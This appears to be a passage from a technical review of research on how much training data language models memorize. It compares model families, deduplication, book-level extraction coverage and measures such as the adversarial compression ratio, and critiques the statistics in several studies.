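Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with T5 models of 77 million to 11 billion parameters, trained on C4, an 806-gigabyte collection of English web pages. Because T5 fills in missing words instead of continuing a text, they removed a random 15% of the tokens from each passage and counted the passage as memorized if the model restored all of them. For a 200-token passage, the model receives 170 tokens and has to restore the other 30.

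Larger T5 models again memorized more, but at far lower rates than GPT-Neo. Among passages that occur 100 times in the training data, the 3-billion-parameter T5 model restored 3.5%, while the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model completed 53.6% when given 150 tokens of context. T5's rate was lower even though it had slightly more context and fewer tokens to produce. The training data, training task and test all differed, so the comparison can't show which of them caused the gap. It does show that the number of parameters alone is a poor guide to the memorization rate.

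They then tested three 1.5-billion-parameter models that differed only in how thoroughly their developers had removed duplicates from C4. One trained on the original data, one on a version without near-duplicate documents, and one on a version without repeated 50-token strings. Among passages that occur fewer than 35 times in the original data, the model trained without repeated strings memorized 1.2%, compared with 3.6% for the model trained on the original.

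Removing duplicates therefore cut memorization to a third with no change in model size. The count given earlier also differs by a factor of about three between the smallest and largest GPT-Neo models, but the largest is 48 times the size of the smallest. The two factors come from different data and different samples, so they are only roughly comparable. Deduplication stopped helping for text that occurs more than about 100 times. Carlini and colleagues suspect that any method fast enough to deduplicate hundreds of gigabytes misses some copies, and a passage with thousands of copies may keep enough for a model to memorize it.

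### Which passages larger models add

A rising rate could mean that each larger model memorizes the same passages as the smaller ones, plus others, or that models of different sizes memorize largely different passages. The Pythia models are well suited to distinguishing these possibilities because all eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, were trained on the same sequences in the same order. The training data of the GPT-Neo models differed slightly between sizes.

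Biderman and colleagues wanted to know whether a developer could train a small model first and use it to predict what a large one would memorize. They prompted the Pythia models with the opening of every training sequence, about 146 million, rather than a sample. The 12-billion-parameter model memorized 1.62% of the sequences, or about 2.4 million. The table compares each smaller model with the 12-billion-parameter model.

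| Pythia model | Share of its memorized sequences that the 12B model also memorized | Share of the 12B model's memorized sequences that it also memorized | Its total relative to the 12B model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 95.6% | 19.7% | 21% |
| 160M | 94.8% | 28.9% | 30% |
| 410M | 94.0% | 40.1% | 43% |
| 1B | 93.1% | 51.2% | 55% |
| 1.4B | 92.6% | 55.4% | 60% |
| 2.8B | 90.9% | 65.8% | 72% |
| 6.9B | 88.4% | 79.5% | 90% |

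The last column can be calculated from the two before it. The sequences that both models memorized make up 95.6% of the 70-million-parameter model's total and 19.7% of the 12-billion-parameter model's total, so the smaller model memorized about 21% as many sequences as the larger one (0.197 / 0.956).

Larger models memorize most of what smaller ones do, and a great deal more. In the GPT-Neo family, too, the largest model memorized 94% of the passages that the smallest had, but these made up only 31% of its total. If a small model memorizes a customer's address, a large one very probably will too. But a developer can take little reassurance from a small model that hasn't memorized the address, because even the 6.9-billion-parameter model missed a fifth of what the 12-billion-parameter one memorized.

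The additions are not spread evenly over different kinds of text. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, sorted the memorized sequences into three groups:

- **Recited** sequences have at least six duplicates in the training data. Software licenses and Bible verses are typical.
- **Reconstructed** sequences follow a simple template, such as a list of numbers that counts upward.
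- **Recollected** sequences are all the others, which are rare and follow no such template.

Recited text was the majority at every size, but recollected text grew fastest, from 4.49% of what the 70-million-parameter model memorized to 11.34% for the 12-billion-parameter model. Prashanth and colleagues used Pythia models trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile. Judging by Biderman and colleagues' overlap figures, the total amount of text these models memorized grew by a factor of about 4.4 between those sizes, so the amount of recollected text would have grown by a factor of about 11.

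The amount of reconstructed text hardly increased with model size, which suggests that even the smallest model could continue simple templates. This supports the conclusion from the GPT-2 control, because reconstructed text should have increased too if larger models were only better at continuing patterns.

A sequence counted as "rare" here, though, may be rare only as an exact string of tokens, while its wording is common. Much of the recollected prose is legal or religious text, which usually circulates in many versions. Prashanth and colleagues suggest that the model memorizes small differences between translations of a prayer, or between numbered clauses of a law. The elevenfold growth therefore does not measure how much more private or one-off text a large model memorizes.

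### Whether memorization slows down in larger models

Chen, Han and Miyao (2024), in *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models*, also tested the whole training set, using the deduplicated Pythia models. They tracked how the share of correct tokens in each sequence changed from one model size to the next. More than 90% of the highly memorized sequences stayed highly memorized in a larger model, and only a small share of the low-scoring sequences moved up.

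They found that the number of fully memorized sequences rose much more between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters than between 2.8 and 12 billion. They took this to suggest that models have a maximum capacity for memorization, and that even a very large model could not memorize the whole dataset.

This comparison doesn't support the conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true. The first step is a 40-fold increase in parameters and the second is 4.3-fold, so a log-linear trend would produce the same pattern without any slowdown. The table above allows a fairer comparison. From 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the total rises from 21% to 72% of the largest model's, or about 32 percentage points per tenfold increase in size. From 2.8 to 12 billion, it rises by another 28 points, or about 44 per tenfold increase. For the deduplicated models, the corresponding rates are 32 and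 41. On a logarithmic scale, memorization in Pythia was therefore growing slightly faster at the largest sizes tested.

Pythia's memorization per parameter falls as the models get larger. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Frequency* that memorization grew about threefold from the smallest model to the largest, while efficiency per parameter declined. Similarly, the 12-billion-parameter model in the table has about 171 times as many parameters as the 70-million one but memorized only about five times as many sequences. Any log-linear trend would produce this decline, so it is not evidence that a limit is near. Measuring how much a parameter can store requires experiments that control what the model has to memorize.

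Chen and colleagues found that when they lengthened the suffix, the number of memorized sequences fell more in larger models. They took this to mean that most of the larger models' memorized sequences were "less rooted" than those of smaller models. But larger models have more memorized sequences, so a larger drop in number can be a smaller share of the total. When Biderman and colleagues required twice as many matching tokens, the number of sequences memorized by the 70-million-parameter model fell from 21% to about 15% of the number memorized by the 12-billion-parameter model. The smaller model therefore lost a larger share of its memorized sequences.

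### Passages that larger models lose

The overlap between sizes is never complete. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia model failed to complete 11.6% of the sequences that the 6.9-billion one had memorized. Zhang and colleagues call this forgetting and report that it increases with model size, from 0% for the 70-million model to 20% for the 12-billion one on one of their measures. They suggest that larger models may discard specific memories that conflict with more general patterns they have learned.

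"Forgetting" is a misleading term here because the 6.9-billion and 12-billion models are separate, not stages of one model. A sequence counts as forgotten if a smaller model memorized it and the larger one did not. The 70-million model automatically scores 0% because there is no smaller model to compare it with. The largest model is compared with the most smaller models, so it has the most chances to miss a sequence that one of them memorized. The measure is also looser than the usual test. By default, Zhang and colleagues count a sequence as memorized if more than half of the short token runs in the true suffix appear in the output, and their results on size come from only 1,000 sequences. Their 20% is therefore not comparable with the 11.6% from Biderman and colleagues.

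Some of the losses are probably ordinary variation between training runs. Biderman and colleagues compared the 12-billion-parameter model with an earlier copy saved after about a sixth of its training. The finished model failed to reproduce about 8% of the sequences the early copy had memorized. If a single model changes that much during training, a difference of 11.6% between two separately trained models may have little to do with their sizes. Comparing two 12-billion-parameter models trained from different random starting points would show how much results vary between runs, but none of these surveys did so.

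In other cases the larger model fails the test because it writes better text than the original. Carlini and colleagues found 35 passages that only the smallest GPT-Neo model had memorized, compared with 2,860 that only the largest had. One of the 35 is a conference announcement in which "United Kingdom" is cut off after "Kingdo". The smallest model copied the error, while the two largest wrote the word in full. Another is a software license with unusual line breaks, which the larger models laid out differently. Both passages count as not memorized by the larger models, although those models reproduced almost the same text.

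### What a survey cannot show about cause

A survey of fully trained models records which passages each model completes, but it can't show whether the model would have completed them without being trained on them. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) point out in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* that the prefix completion test assumes it would not have.

Counterfactual memorization, described earlier, checks this assumption directly. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) measured it, but with models and datasets far smaller than those in use even then. Lesci and colleagues instead used the copies of Pythia that its developers saved during training. They measured how much the model's log-probability for a batch of passages rose after it trained on that batch, then subtracted the rise over the same period for passages it never trained on:

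effect = (after − before, trained passages) − (after − before, untrained passages).

Suppose the average log-probability rises by 5 for the trained passages and by 3 for the untrained ones. The model was improving at this kind of text anyway, so only the remaining 2 counts as memorization. The method assumes that both groups would have improved by the same amount if the model had not trained on the batch.

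By this measure too, memorization was stronger and lasted longer in larger models. It also depended on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights, and on when a passage appeared in training. By the end of the first pass through the data, the model retained the most recent batches best and had lost many earlier ones.

The 70-million-parameter model showed no lasting effect, although the survey implies that a model of that size can complete nearly half a million training sequences. The two results are compatible because Lesci and colleagues averaged over ordinary passages from deduplicated data. The sequences that such a small model can recite are a fraction of a percent of the total, too few to change the average.

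Their method addresses the missing comparison for each passage, but whether size itself causes the increase is a separate question. Prashanth and colleagues argue that differences between the Pythia models support causal claims about size because every model saw the same data in the same order. This is a much stronger basis for such claims than comparing unrelated models, but the experiment is imperfect because developers usually lower the learning rate as models grow, and the learning rate affects memorization.

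Even if size is the cause within Pythia, the result applies only when a developer enlarges the model and keeps the data fixed. Developers usually change the data too, and this can outweigh the effect of size. An OPT model with 66 billion parameters, whose deduplicated training data only partly overlaps with the Pile, memorized a smaller share of the Pile than the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo model did.

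## Comparisons across model families and kinds of text

The 66-billion-parameter OPT model memorized less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model, despite being more than 500 times its size. Carlini and colleagues tested OPT models from 125 million parameters upward and found that memorization increased with model size, following nearly the same trend as in GPT-Neo. The effect was orders of magnitude smaller, however, so a forecast based on GPT-Neo would have been badly wrong for OPT.

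Carlini and colleagues offered two explanations for OPT's low measured memorization. One is that OPT's developers removed duplicates from the data before training, and careful curation may reduce memorization. The other is that OPT's dataset leaves out parts of the Pile and adds many new sources, and even a slight shift in the data may change which passages a model memorizes. If curation explains the result, OPT memorizes little of any text, but if the shift does, OPT may memorize a lot of text that a test built from the Pile would miss. Without OPT's training data, they could not tell which explanation was right.

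Later results from Nasr and colleagues suggest that neither explanation is enough. They searched each model's output for 50-token strings that also occur in a reference collection. For OPT, this collection was nine terabytes of text, combining the Pile with three other large datasets. In a billion tokens of output, the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model produced only 108,787 different matching strings, compared with 591,475 for the largest GPT-Neo model. If OPT's training on other web text explained the gap, searching this larger collection should have narrowed it more. Deduplication also made little difference for Pythia, whose 6.9-billion-parameter model produced about 1.3 million matching strings with or without it. Nasr and colleagues point to a third difference, the length of training. OPT's developers trained it for fewer steps than its size calls for, and families with longer training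 tended to memorize more.

### Six families under one test

In a 2026 comparison, Chen and colleagues tested 20 models from six families, ranging from 160 million to 32 billion parameters. The families are Pythia, StarCoder (trained only on code), OpenLLaMA (an open reproduction of Meta's Llama) and three generations of OLMo, counted separately. The researchers divided each family's training data into domains, such as a programming language or a type of document, and drew 300,000 sequences from each, with 32-token prefixes and suffixes.

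Larger models memorized more in every family, and the increase was close to log-linear. Rates differed much more between families, by up to about 100-fold. StarCoder had the highest rate, at nearly 10%, and OLMo 1 had the lowest. The table shows the models closest to 7 billion parameters. The rates are approximate because they assume that every domain supplied its full 300,000 sequences.

| Model | Domains | Memorized sequences | Rate, all domains | Rate, code only |
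|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder 7B | 21 | 524,708 | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | 6 | 26,681 | 1.5% | 5.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 14 | 60,509 | 1.4% | 4.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 48 | about 164,000 | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 17 | 10,531 | 0.2% | 2.8% |
| OLMo 1 7B | 19 | 11,287 | 0.2% | 1.3% |

StarCoder's memorization rate was about 40 times that of OLMo 1, a model of the same size. Within OLMo 2, going from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters multiplied the number of memorized sequences by only about 2.5. Even the 1-billion-parameter StarCoder model, at about 6.8%, had three times the rate of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model.

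Much of the difference comes from the kind of text. Models memorize code more readily than prose, and StarCoder's sample is all code. If the comparison covers only code, the gap between StarCoder and OLMo 1 shrinks from about 40-fold to about sixfold. The remaining gap may partly reflect different kinds of code, since StarCoder 7B memorized about 25% of the Scala sequences, 7% of the Python and 3.5% of the Ruby.

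The choice of sequences can also change the result for a single model. For Pythia 12B, Chen and colleagues' counts imply a rate of about 0.2%, while the complete survey by Biderman and colleagues found 1.62% with the same prefix and suffix lengths. This roughly eightfold difference must come from the passages tested or how they were prepared. Chen and colleagues gave 17 domains equal weight and used a version of the Pile without several copyrighted sources. The effect of model size also differs, as Pythia's count rose by 27% from 1 billion to 12 billion parameters in their sample and by about 80% in the complete survey. Sampling could therefore explain a severalfold difference between two families, but probably not a 40-fold one.

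The amount of text in a 32-token suffix also varies between families, because each has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Chen and colleagues found that some 64-token sequences from OLMo 2 were only 46 tokens long with Llama 2's tokenizer. Models with shorter tokens therefore have to reproduce less text to pass.

Models of one family also resemble each other internally. Chen and colleagues disabled, one at a time, the attention heads, which let a model draw on earlier tokens, and recorded how much of each memorized sequence changed. The most important heads were spread across the layers in much the same way in all the Pythia models, with an average similarity of about 0.9. The three OLMo generations also resembled one another, while StarCoder was the least like the other models.

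### The share memorized and the amount memorized

OLMo 3 had a lower memorization rate than OLMo 2 at both sizes they share, about 1.1% versus 1.4% at 7 billion parameters and 1.7% versus 2.3% at 32 billion. Chen and colleagues attribute this to OLMo 3's larger training set of 6 trillion tokens. They add that the absolute number of memorized sequences still increased.

The counts in the table do not show such an increase. OLMo 3's count is higher mainly because the researchers tested more than three times as many sequences, from 48 domains instead of 14. To compare the total amounts, one would have to multiply each model's rate by the size of its training data:

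amount memorized = memorization rate × size of the training data.

Suppose one model memorizes 1% of 1 trillion tokens and another memorizes 0.5% of 4 trillion. The second has memorized twice as much text, 20 billion tokens instead of 10 billion, despite its lower rate. By the same arithmetic, OLMo 3 7B would have memorized more text in total than OLMo 2 7B if its training data were more than about a quarter larger. This is only a rough guide, because a sample that gives every domain equal weight does not estimate the rate for the whole training set.

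The memorization rate is the better measure of the risk to one document in the training data, but the total amount of memorized text matters more to a developer facing claims from many copyright holders. If a developer adds training data faster than memorization grows, the rate falls even though the model memorizes more text in total.

### How the mix of text changes with size

As models grow, prose makes up more of what they memorize. Chen and colleagues sorted the domains into structural text (mostly code and mathematics), semi-structural text (such as legal documents), and free text.

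| Family | Sizes compared | Structural | Semi-structural | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1B to 12B | 75.1% to 74.3% | 19.4% to 17.1% | 5.5% to 8.6% |
| OLMo 1 | 1B to 7B | 57.1% to 49.7% | 32.3% to 34.6% | 10.6% to 15.7% |
| OLMo 2 | 7B to 32B | 44.7% to 39.8% | 9.7% to 12.1% | 45.6% to 48.1% |
| OLMo 3 | 7B to 32B | 49.0% to 44.4% | 6.4% to 7.9% | 44.7% to 47.7% |
| OpenLLaMA | 3B to 13B | 65.9% to 58.7% | 12.1% to 13.2% | 21.9% to 28.1% |

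Chen and colleagues found that the 13-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model memorized 22% more sequences from GitHub, a site for sharing code, than the 3-billion-parameter model did, and twice as many from ordinary web pages. They conclude that larger models stop memorizing additional structural text and add prose instead, but in these counts memorized code kept growing, though more slowly than prose.

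They suggest that larger models memorize prose better because they understand language better. A simpler possibility is that even small models memorize the most repetitive code, so larger models have more room to improve on prose. This fits the finding that, within a family, the sequences that larger models memorized contained less frequent tokens on average, which suggests that larger models need less repetition.

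The columns are hard to compare across families because their groups contain different kinds of text. Pythia's structural group includes emails and parliamentary proceedings, and its free-text group includes mathematics. OLMo 2's free-text group includes a domain of mixed documents and Flan, a collection of instructions and answers that supplied about a quarter of the sequences the 7-billion-parameter model memorized. OLMo 2 therefore did not necessarily memorize more ordinary prose than Pythia.

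### A larger multilingual model that memorized less

Larger models within a family generally memorize more, but at least one family, mT5, is an exception. *Shared Path* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured memorization in 95 languages in mGPT models, which continue a text from left to right, and mT5 models, which fill in hidden tokens like the T5 models described earlier. With the longest prompts, the exact memorization rate of mGPT rose from 0.32% at 1.3 billion parameters to 1.56% at 13 billion. For mT5, it rose from 0.25% for the small model to 0.90% for the base model, then fell to 0.49% for the large one.

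Luo and colleagues noticed that mT5-large often produced broken text when filling gaps, and they suspect that this lowered its score. mT5-large also gave the correct hidden tokens a lower probability than mT5-base did, so the problem is not limited to the text it generated. It may be worse at this task. Among the T5 models that Carlini and colleagues tested, the larger ones memorized more, so filling in hidden tokens does not by itself make larger models memorize less.

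Luo and colleagues compared two types of model, mT5-base and a version of mGPT with the same training data and tokenizer. Which model appeared to memorize more depended on the length of the prompt. With 35 tokens of context, mGPT memorized 0.22% and mT5-base 0.07%. With 135 tokens, mGPT memorized 0.56% and mT5-base 0.90%. These tests required only 15 matching tokens, so some of the matches are probably predictable text.

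The differences between languages were more stable, and languages with high rates in one model usually had high rates in the family's other sizes too (correlations of at least 0.71). A language's exact memorization rate correlated only weakly with its amount of training text (−0.13 for the mGPT model just described). Among similar languages, those with less training text tended to have higher rates, but this correlation was also weak for exact matches (−0.24).

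### When measures of memorized output disagree

The tests so far start from a known passage. Nasr and colleagues instead generated a billion tokens from each model and counted the memorized text in two ways. One measure is the share of output tokens that belong to a matching 50-token string. The other is the number of different matching strings, ignoring repeats.

| Model | Share of output memorized | Different strings |
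|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 0.236% | 444,948 |
| GPT-Neo 6B | 0.220% | 591,475 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.453% | 811,384 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.548% | 1,281,172 |
| RedPajama 7B | 1.438% | 2,899,995 |
| LLaMA 7B | 0.294% | 627,719 |
| LLaMA 65B | 0.789% | 2,934,762 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.515% | 1,322,674 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.069% | 101,585 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.122% | 199,520 |

GPT-Neo 6B had a slightly lower share of memorized output than GPT-Neo 2.7B but produced a third more distinct memorized strings. The number of distinct strings better reflects how much a model has memorized, while the share reflects how often a user would see memorized text.

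In every family that Nasr and colleagues tested at more than one size, the larger model produced more distinct memorized strings. Across families, size predicted the number of strings poorly. RedPajama 7B produced nearly as many as LLaMA 65B, and Falcon 40B produced fewer than GPT-Neo 1.3B. Mistral 7B produced 13 times as many as Falcon 7B. (One sentence in the paper suggests that Mistral memorizes less than Falcon, which contradicts the paper's own table.)

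Some of these differences could come from the reference collection. It includes the data used to train the GPT-Neo, Pythia and RedPajama models, but the developers of LLaMA, Mistral and Falcon did not release their full training sets. If the collection covers Mistral's data better than Falcon's, researchers will detect a larger share of Mistral's memorized text. Nasr and colleagues think a tenfold difference is probably too large for this to be the only cause.

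The ranking can also change with how much text the models generate. Pythia 1.4B produced more memorized strings than GPT-Neo 6B in the first billion tokens, 811,384 against 591,475. But Pythia had memorized less text and began to repeat itself sooner, and GPT-Neo 6B overtook it after about 60 billion queries.

A statistical correction did not solve this problem. Nasr and colleagues used the Good–Turing method, which estimates the chance that the next memorized string will be new from how often earlier ones have appeared. From the first billion tokens, they projected at least 4.4 million memorized strings for Pythia 1.4B and 3.6 million for GPT-Neo 6B, which was still the wrong order. With 500 times as much output, GPT-Neo 6B produced more than 30 million. Even a billion-token sample is therefore unreliable for comparing how much two models have memorized.

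### Memorization of particular books

Averages over a dataset are of little use to an author who wants to know whether a model contains a particular book. Cooper and colleagues measured this for 200 books and 14 base models in their study of books. They drew 100 of the books at random from Books3 and chose the other 100, which include bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta. The procedure covers a whole book in overlapping windows:

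1. Take 100 tokens from the start of the book and use the first 50 as the prefix and the other 50 as the suffix.
2. Calculate the probability that the model produces the exact suffix when sampling from its 40 most probable tokens at each step.
3. Move forward 10 characters and repeat to the end of the book. *The Great Gatsby* yields about 27,000 windows.
4. Mark every character that falls within at least one suffix with a probability of 0.1% or more.
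5. Divide the marked characters by the length of the book.

Extraction coverage is measured over overlapping windows of a book, because outsiders don't know where the developer cut the book into training sequences, and a model may complete a passage from one starting point but not from another. Each character falls within a dozen or more suffixes and is counted if extraction succeeds for any one of them, so coverage is more generous than an ordinary memorization rate.

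| Book | Llama 2 13B | Gemma 2 27B | DeepSeek 67B | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 1 65B | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 3.0% | 21.5% | 12.0% | 58.2% | 34.8% | 36.4% | 96.3% |
| *Nineteen Eighty-Four* | 22.5% | 19.2% | 12.5% | 30.6% | 67.3% | 71.2% | 81.2% |
| *Pride and Prejudice* | 22.1% | 10.1% | 33.4% | 27.3% | 72.6% | 74.0% | 84.2% |
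| *Ulysses* | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 10.1% | 76.1% |
| *The Alchemist* | 2.9% | 4.0% | 3.9% | 5.8% | 11.9% | 10.8% | 49.1% |
| *Beloved* | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.6% | 1.9% | 3.6% | 12.5% |
| *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

The last five models all have between 65 and 72 billion parameters, yet their coverage of *Harry Potter* ranges from 12% to 96%. The order of the models also depends on the book. Gemma 2 27B memorized more of *Harry Potter* than the much larger DeepSeek model but less of *Pride and Prejudice*. Llama 3.1 8B, which is not in the table, reached 56.9% on *Pride and Prejudice*, about twice the coverage of Qwen 2.5 72B.

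The developers of DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemma have not said whether they used Books3. Their models may have learned famous passages from websites that quote them rather than from the books. For example, the seven largest models had all memorized the same two passages of *Beloved*, and both contain quotations that appear all over the web. Low coverage of a book may therefore mean that the developer never used the whole text.

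This explanation does not apply to the Llama models, because Meta trained all of them on Books3. Coverage of *Ulysses* still rose from 1.6% for Llama 1 65B to 10.1% for Llama 2 70B and 76.1% for Llama 3.1 70B. Size hardly changed between these models, so the increase must come from the rest of the data or from the training. Newer Llama models usually memorized more, but coverage of *The Hobbit*, for example, fell from 19.8% to 15.0% between Llama 1 and Llama 2 before rising to 68.7%.

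Google's reports of lower rates for its newer models do not contradict this, because those rates are averages over a whole training set, and some of these books may appear in the training data many times. A model's release date is therefore no better than its size as a guide to how much it has memorized.

### Why an average rate says little about one book

Cooper and colleagues also calculated ordinary average rates for 13 models. They drew 4,000 books at random, took ten sequences from each, and repeated this three times with different books. Llama 3.1 70B had the highest rate, about 0.6%, with the same 0.1% probability threshold. The same model had memorized practically all of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. (The coverage figure of 81.2% is lower because the Books3 file also contains a foreword and an appendix that the model had not memorized.)

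The average can be as low as 0.6% even when a few books are almost completely memorized, because most books contribute almost nothing. Even Llama 3.1 70B covered less than 2% of most of the 200 books, and much of what it did reproduce was copyright notices and well-known quotations. Coverage can vary just as much among books by the same author. Llama 3.1 70B covered 14.3% of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, 0.9% of *The Water Dancer* and none of *The Beautiful Struggle*. Cooper and colleagues argue that such differences make class actions, in which one case stands for many authors, poorly suited to claims about memorization.

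The book measurements, which include large models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, the developer of Qwen, show that large models from different families often memorize different amounts. The average rates seem to contradict the claim that size is a poor guide between families, because they rose with size across families as well as within them. The exception was Microsoft's Phi 4, a 14-billion-parameter model that scored no higher than models half its size. Microsoft trained it mostly on synthetic data and left out whole copyrighted books. But every model above 14 billion parameters in the experiment that produced these averages was a Llama model, so it could not show whether large models from different families memorize similar amounts.

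Coverage also depends on the probability threshold and the prefix length. For Llama 3.1 70B, coverage of *Harry Potter* fell from 96.3% to 90.9% when each suffix had to have a probability of at least 1%, and to 43.3% when the minimum was 50%. Coverage of *Beloved* rose from 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes, but coverage of some other books in the training data stayed low even with 800 tokens. A novel published in 2025, after Llama 3.1's training data ended, had no coverage at any prefix length except in its copyright notice, so longer prefixes did not create false matches.

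Every window starts from 50 tokens of the real text, so high coverage alone doesn't mean that a model can recite a whole book. Cooper and colleagues therefore tried to generate *Harry Potter* with Llama 3.1 70B, starting with only the book's opening, "Mr. and Mrs. D". They used beam search to produce 50 tokens at a time, feeding the model's output back in as the next prompt. When the model stopped, as it tended to at the ends of chapters, they inserted the next chapter heading. The output was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1, and the differences were mostly in formatting. Cooper and colleagues describe this as an extreme case that does not represent most of the books they tested.

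## Three tests on the same famous quotations

Within a model family, larger models usually memorize more of their training data. The clearest contrary result is in *Memories Retrieved from Many Paths* (Dang and Mohaisen, 2025), which tested five Pythia models on 95 famous quotations and found that the largest model completed the fewest. But the memorization rate rose with model size when Dang and Mohaisen applied their own test to the same quotations, and it also rose under an older test designed by the researchers who supplied the quotations.

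### A completion rate that falls with size

The 160-million-parameter model completed 67% of the quotations, and the 410-million-parameter model completed 76%. The rate then fell to 73% at 1.4 billion parameters, 55% at 6.9 billion and 46% at 12 billion. By contrast, Carlini and colleagues found that the rate in the GPT-Neo family rose by 19 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size.

Chance is an unlikely explanation for the fall. Treating the results as independent samples of 95, the drop from 76% to 46% is about 4.5 standard errors. They are not really independent, because both models received the same quotations. The proper comparison depends on how many quotations the larger model lost and how many it gained:

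standard errors = (lost − gained) / √(lost + gained).

Dang and Mohaisen do not report these two numbers, but the totals limit what they can be. The 410-million-parameter model completed about 72 quotations and the 12-billion-parameter model about 44. If the larger model missed 28 quotations that the smaller one completed, and completed none that the smaller one missed, the drop is 5.3 standard errors. If the two numbers were instead 51 and 23, the highest the totals allow, the drop would still be 3.3 standard errors.

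So the result would probably hold for similar quotations tested in the same way. But it comes from one small set of short, much-repeated texts and one model family. Chen and colleagues found in 2024 that larger Pythia models memorize more of their training data in general, so the family alone can't explain the fall. The cause must involve the quotations or how the researchers tested them.

### Why a small model might complete two thirds

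The 67% for the smallest model is almost as surprising as the fall. According to Biderman and colleagues, a Pythia model of that size memorized only about 0.5% of all its training sequences. Famous quotations occur far more often than most text, which would raise the rate, and the length of the suffix probably matters too.

Dang and Mohaisen call the experiment a preliminary analysis and do not say where they split each quotation into prefix and suffix. The position of the split makes a large difference in such short texts. Hamlet's "To be or not to be, that is the question" is 12 tokens, including the full stop, so a model must produce nine tokens after a three-token prefix but only two after a ten-token prefix.

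Dang and Mohaisen's definition allows an even easier test. A text counts as memorized if greedy decoding from at least one cut point produces the rest. A model that can complete a quotation from an early cut can also produce the last token when given everything before it, because greedy decoding follows the same path. Taken literally, the definition therefore requires the model to predict only the last token, which is often a full stop. A small model could plausibly do this for two thirds of famous quotations. Dang and Mohaisen may well have used a stricter cut, but their paper doesn't make this clear.

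Even a stricter cut would leave suffixes much shorter than the usual 32 or 50 tokens. Predictability could account for about a quarter of the apparent memorization that Cooper and colleagues measured on Wikipedia with 10-token suffixes. Dang and Mohaisen did not report prefix completion on unseen sentences, so there is no estimate of how many quotations the smallest model could complete without having memorized them.

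### Measuring memorization as compression

The quotations come from Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, who refer to a set of 100, not 95. They wanted a test that needs no choice of prefix and suffix length, and that a model can't pass simply because it has learned to refuse. They argue that if a model produces a text from a prompt shorter than the text itself, the text must be stored in its weights in some form. Their measure is the adversarial compression ratio, or ACR:

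ACR = |*y*| / |*x\**|.

Here *y* is the text, *x\** is the shortest prompt after which greedy decoding produces exactly *y*, and the vertical bars denote length in tokens. The prompt can be any string of tokens, including a meaningless one. A text counts as memorized if its ACR is greater than 1. For Hamlet's line, Schwarzschild and colleagues found a four-token prompt, which gives an ACR of 12 / 4 = 3. If the shortest prompt had been 15 tokens, the ACR would have been 0.8 and the line would not have counted as memorized.

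Nobody can try every possible prompt, so the test uses an automated search over token strings to find a short one. The search may miss a shorter prompt, which would make the measured ratio too low.

Schwarzschild and colleagues checked the measure on texts that no model should have memorized. They generated 100 strings of 3 to 17 random tokens and took sentences from Associated Press articles published in November 2023, after Pythia was trained. The search never found a prompt shorter than its target in either group. With the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, 47% of the famous quotations had an ACR above 1, and the average was 1.17. A few Wikipedia sentences from the training data also had an ACR above 1. One was "The Burton is a historic apartment building located at Indianapolis, Indiana", which appears many times on the internet.

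They report that they never observed compression of text from outside the training data, but in another of their experiments, the same model could still compress 11% of the quotations after ChatGPT had reworded them. Some of the rewordings may have been so close to the original that the model's memory of it helped, or may themselves have been in the training data. In the first case, an ACR above 1 shows that the model has memorized similar text, but not necessarily the exact text being tested.

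Cooper and colleagues found a more direct counterexample in a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals. Llama 2 13B could not have seen the remark in training, but the search found a 22-token prompt that made the model produce all 23 tokens of it, an ACR of 1.05. For comparison, the search found a 14-token prompt for a well-known 17-token line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take", an ACR of 1.21.

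The Brunson example doesn't meet the original definition, though, because Cooper and colleagues relaxed the rule for success. They counted a prompt as successful if the text's tokens had a geometric mean probability of at least 0.9, even if greedy decoding did not produce the text. Over 23 tokens, that guarantees only about a 9% chance (0.9²³) of producing the whole remark in one sample. They changed the rule because the released code often accepted prompts that didn't work. In 11 of their 16 runs, a prompt that the code marked as successful failed to produce the text under greedy decoding. They do not claim that this error affected the published results.

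The prompt may also contain part of the answer. The four-token prompt for Hamlet's line contains "TOBE", and the Brunson prompt reuses several of his words. Cooper and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, adding a penalty to the prompt's length for each reused token. With a one-token penalty, a single reused token would lower the Brunson ratio to 23 / 23 = 1, which is no longer above the threshold. The Gretzky ratio would stay the same because its prompt reuses none of the line's words.

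The threshold of 1 is a convention. Schwarzschild and colleagues also tried comparing each text's ACR with the ratio an ordinary compression program achieved on it, and far fewer texts then counted as memorized. Another weakness is that the search is slow, because it has to try several prompt lengths for each text. With models of less than 7 billion parameters, a text took from a few minutes to about 10 hours on one graphics processor. Larger models took about as long on four processors.

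### Counting the prompts that work

Dang and Mohaisen's test, multi-prefix memorization, counts how many different prompts produce a text, on the theory that a model can retrieve a well-memorized text in many ways. The test first calculates a score from the model's response to the text's opening words. This score determines how many prompts the search has to find.

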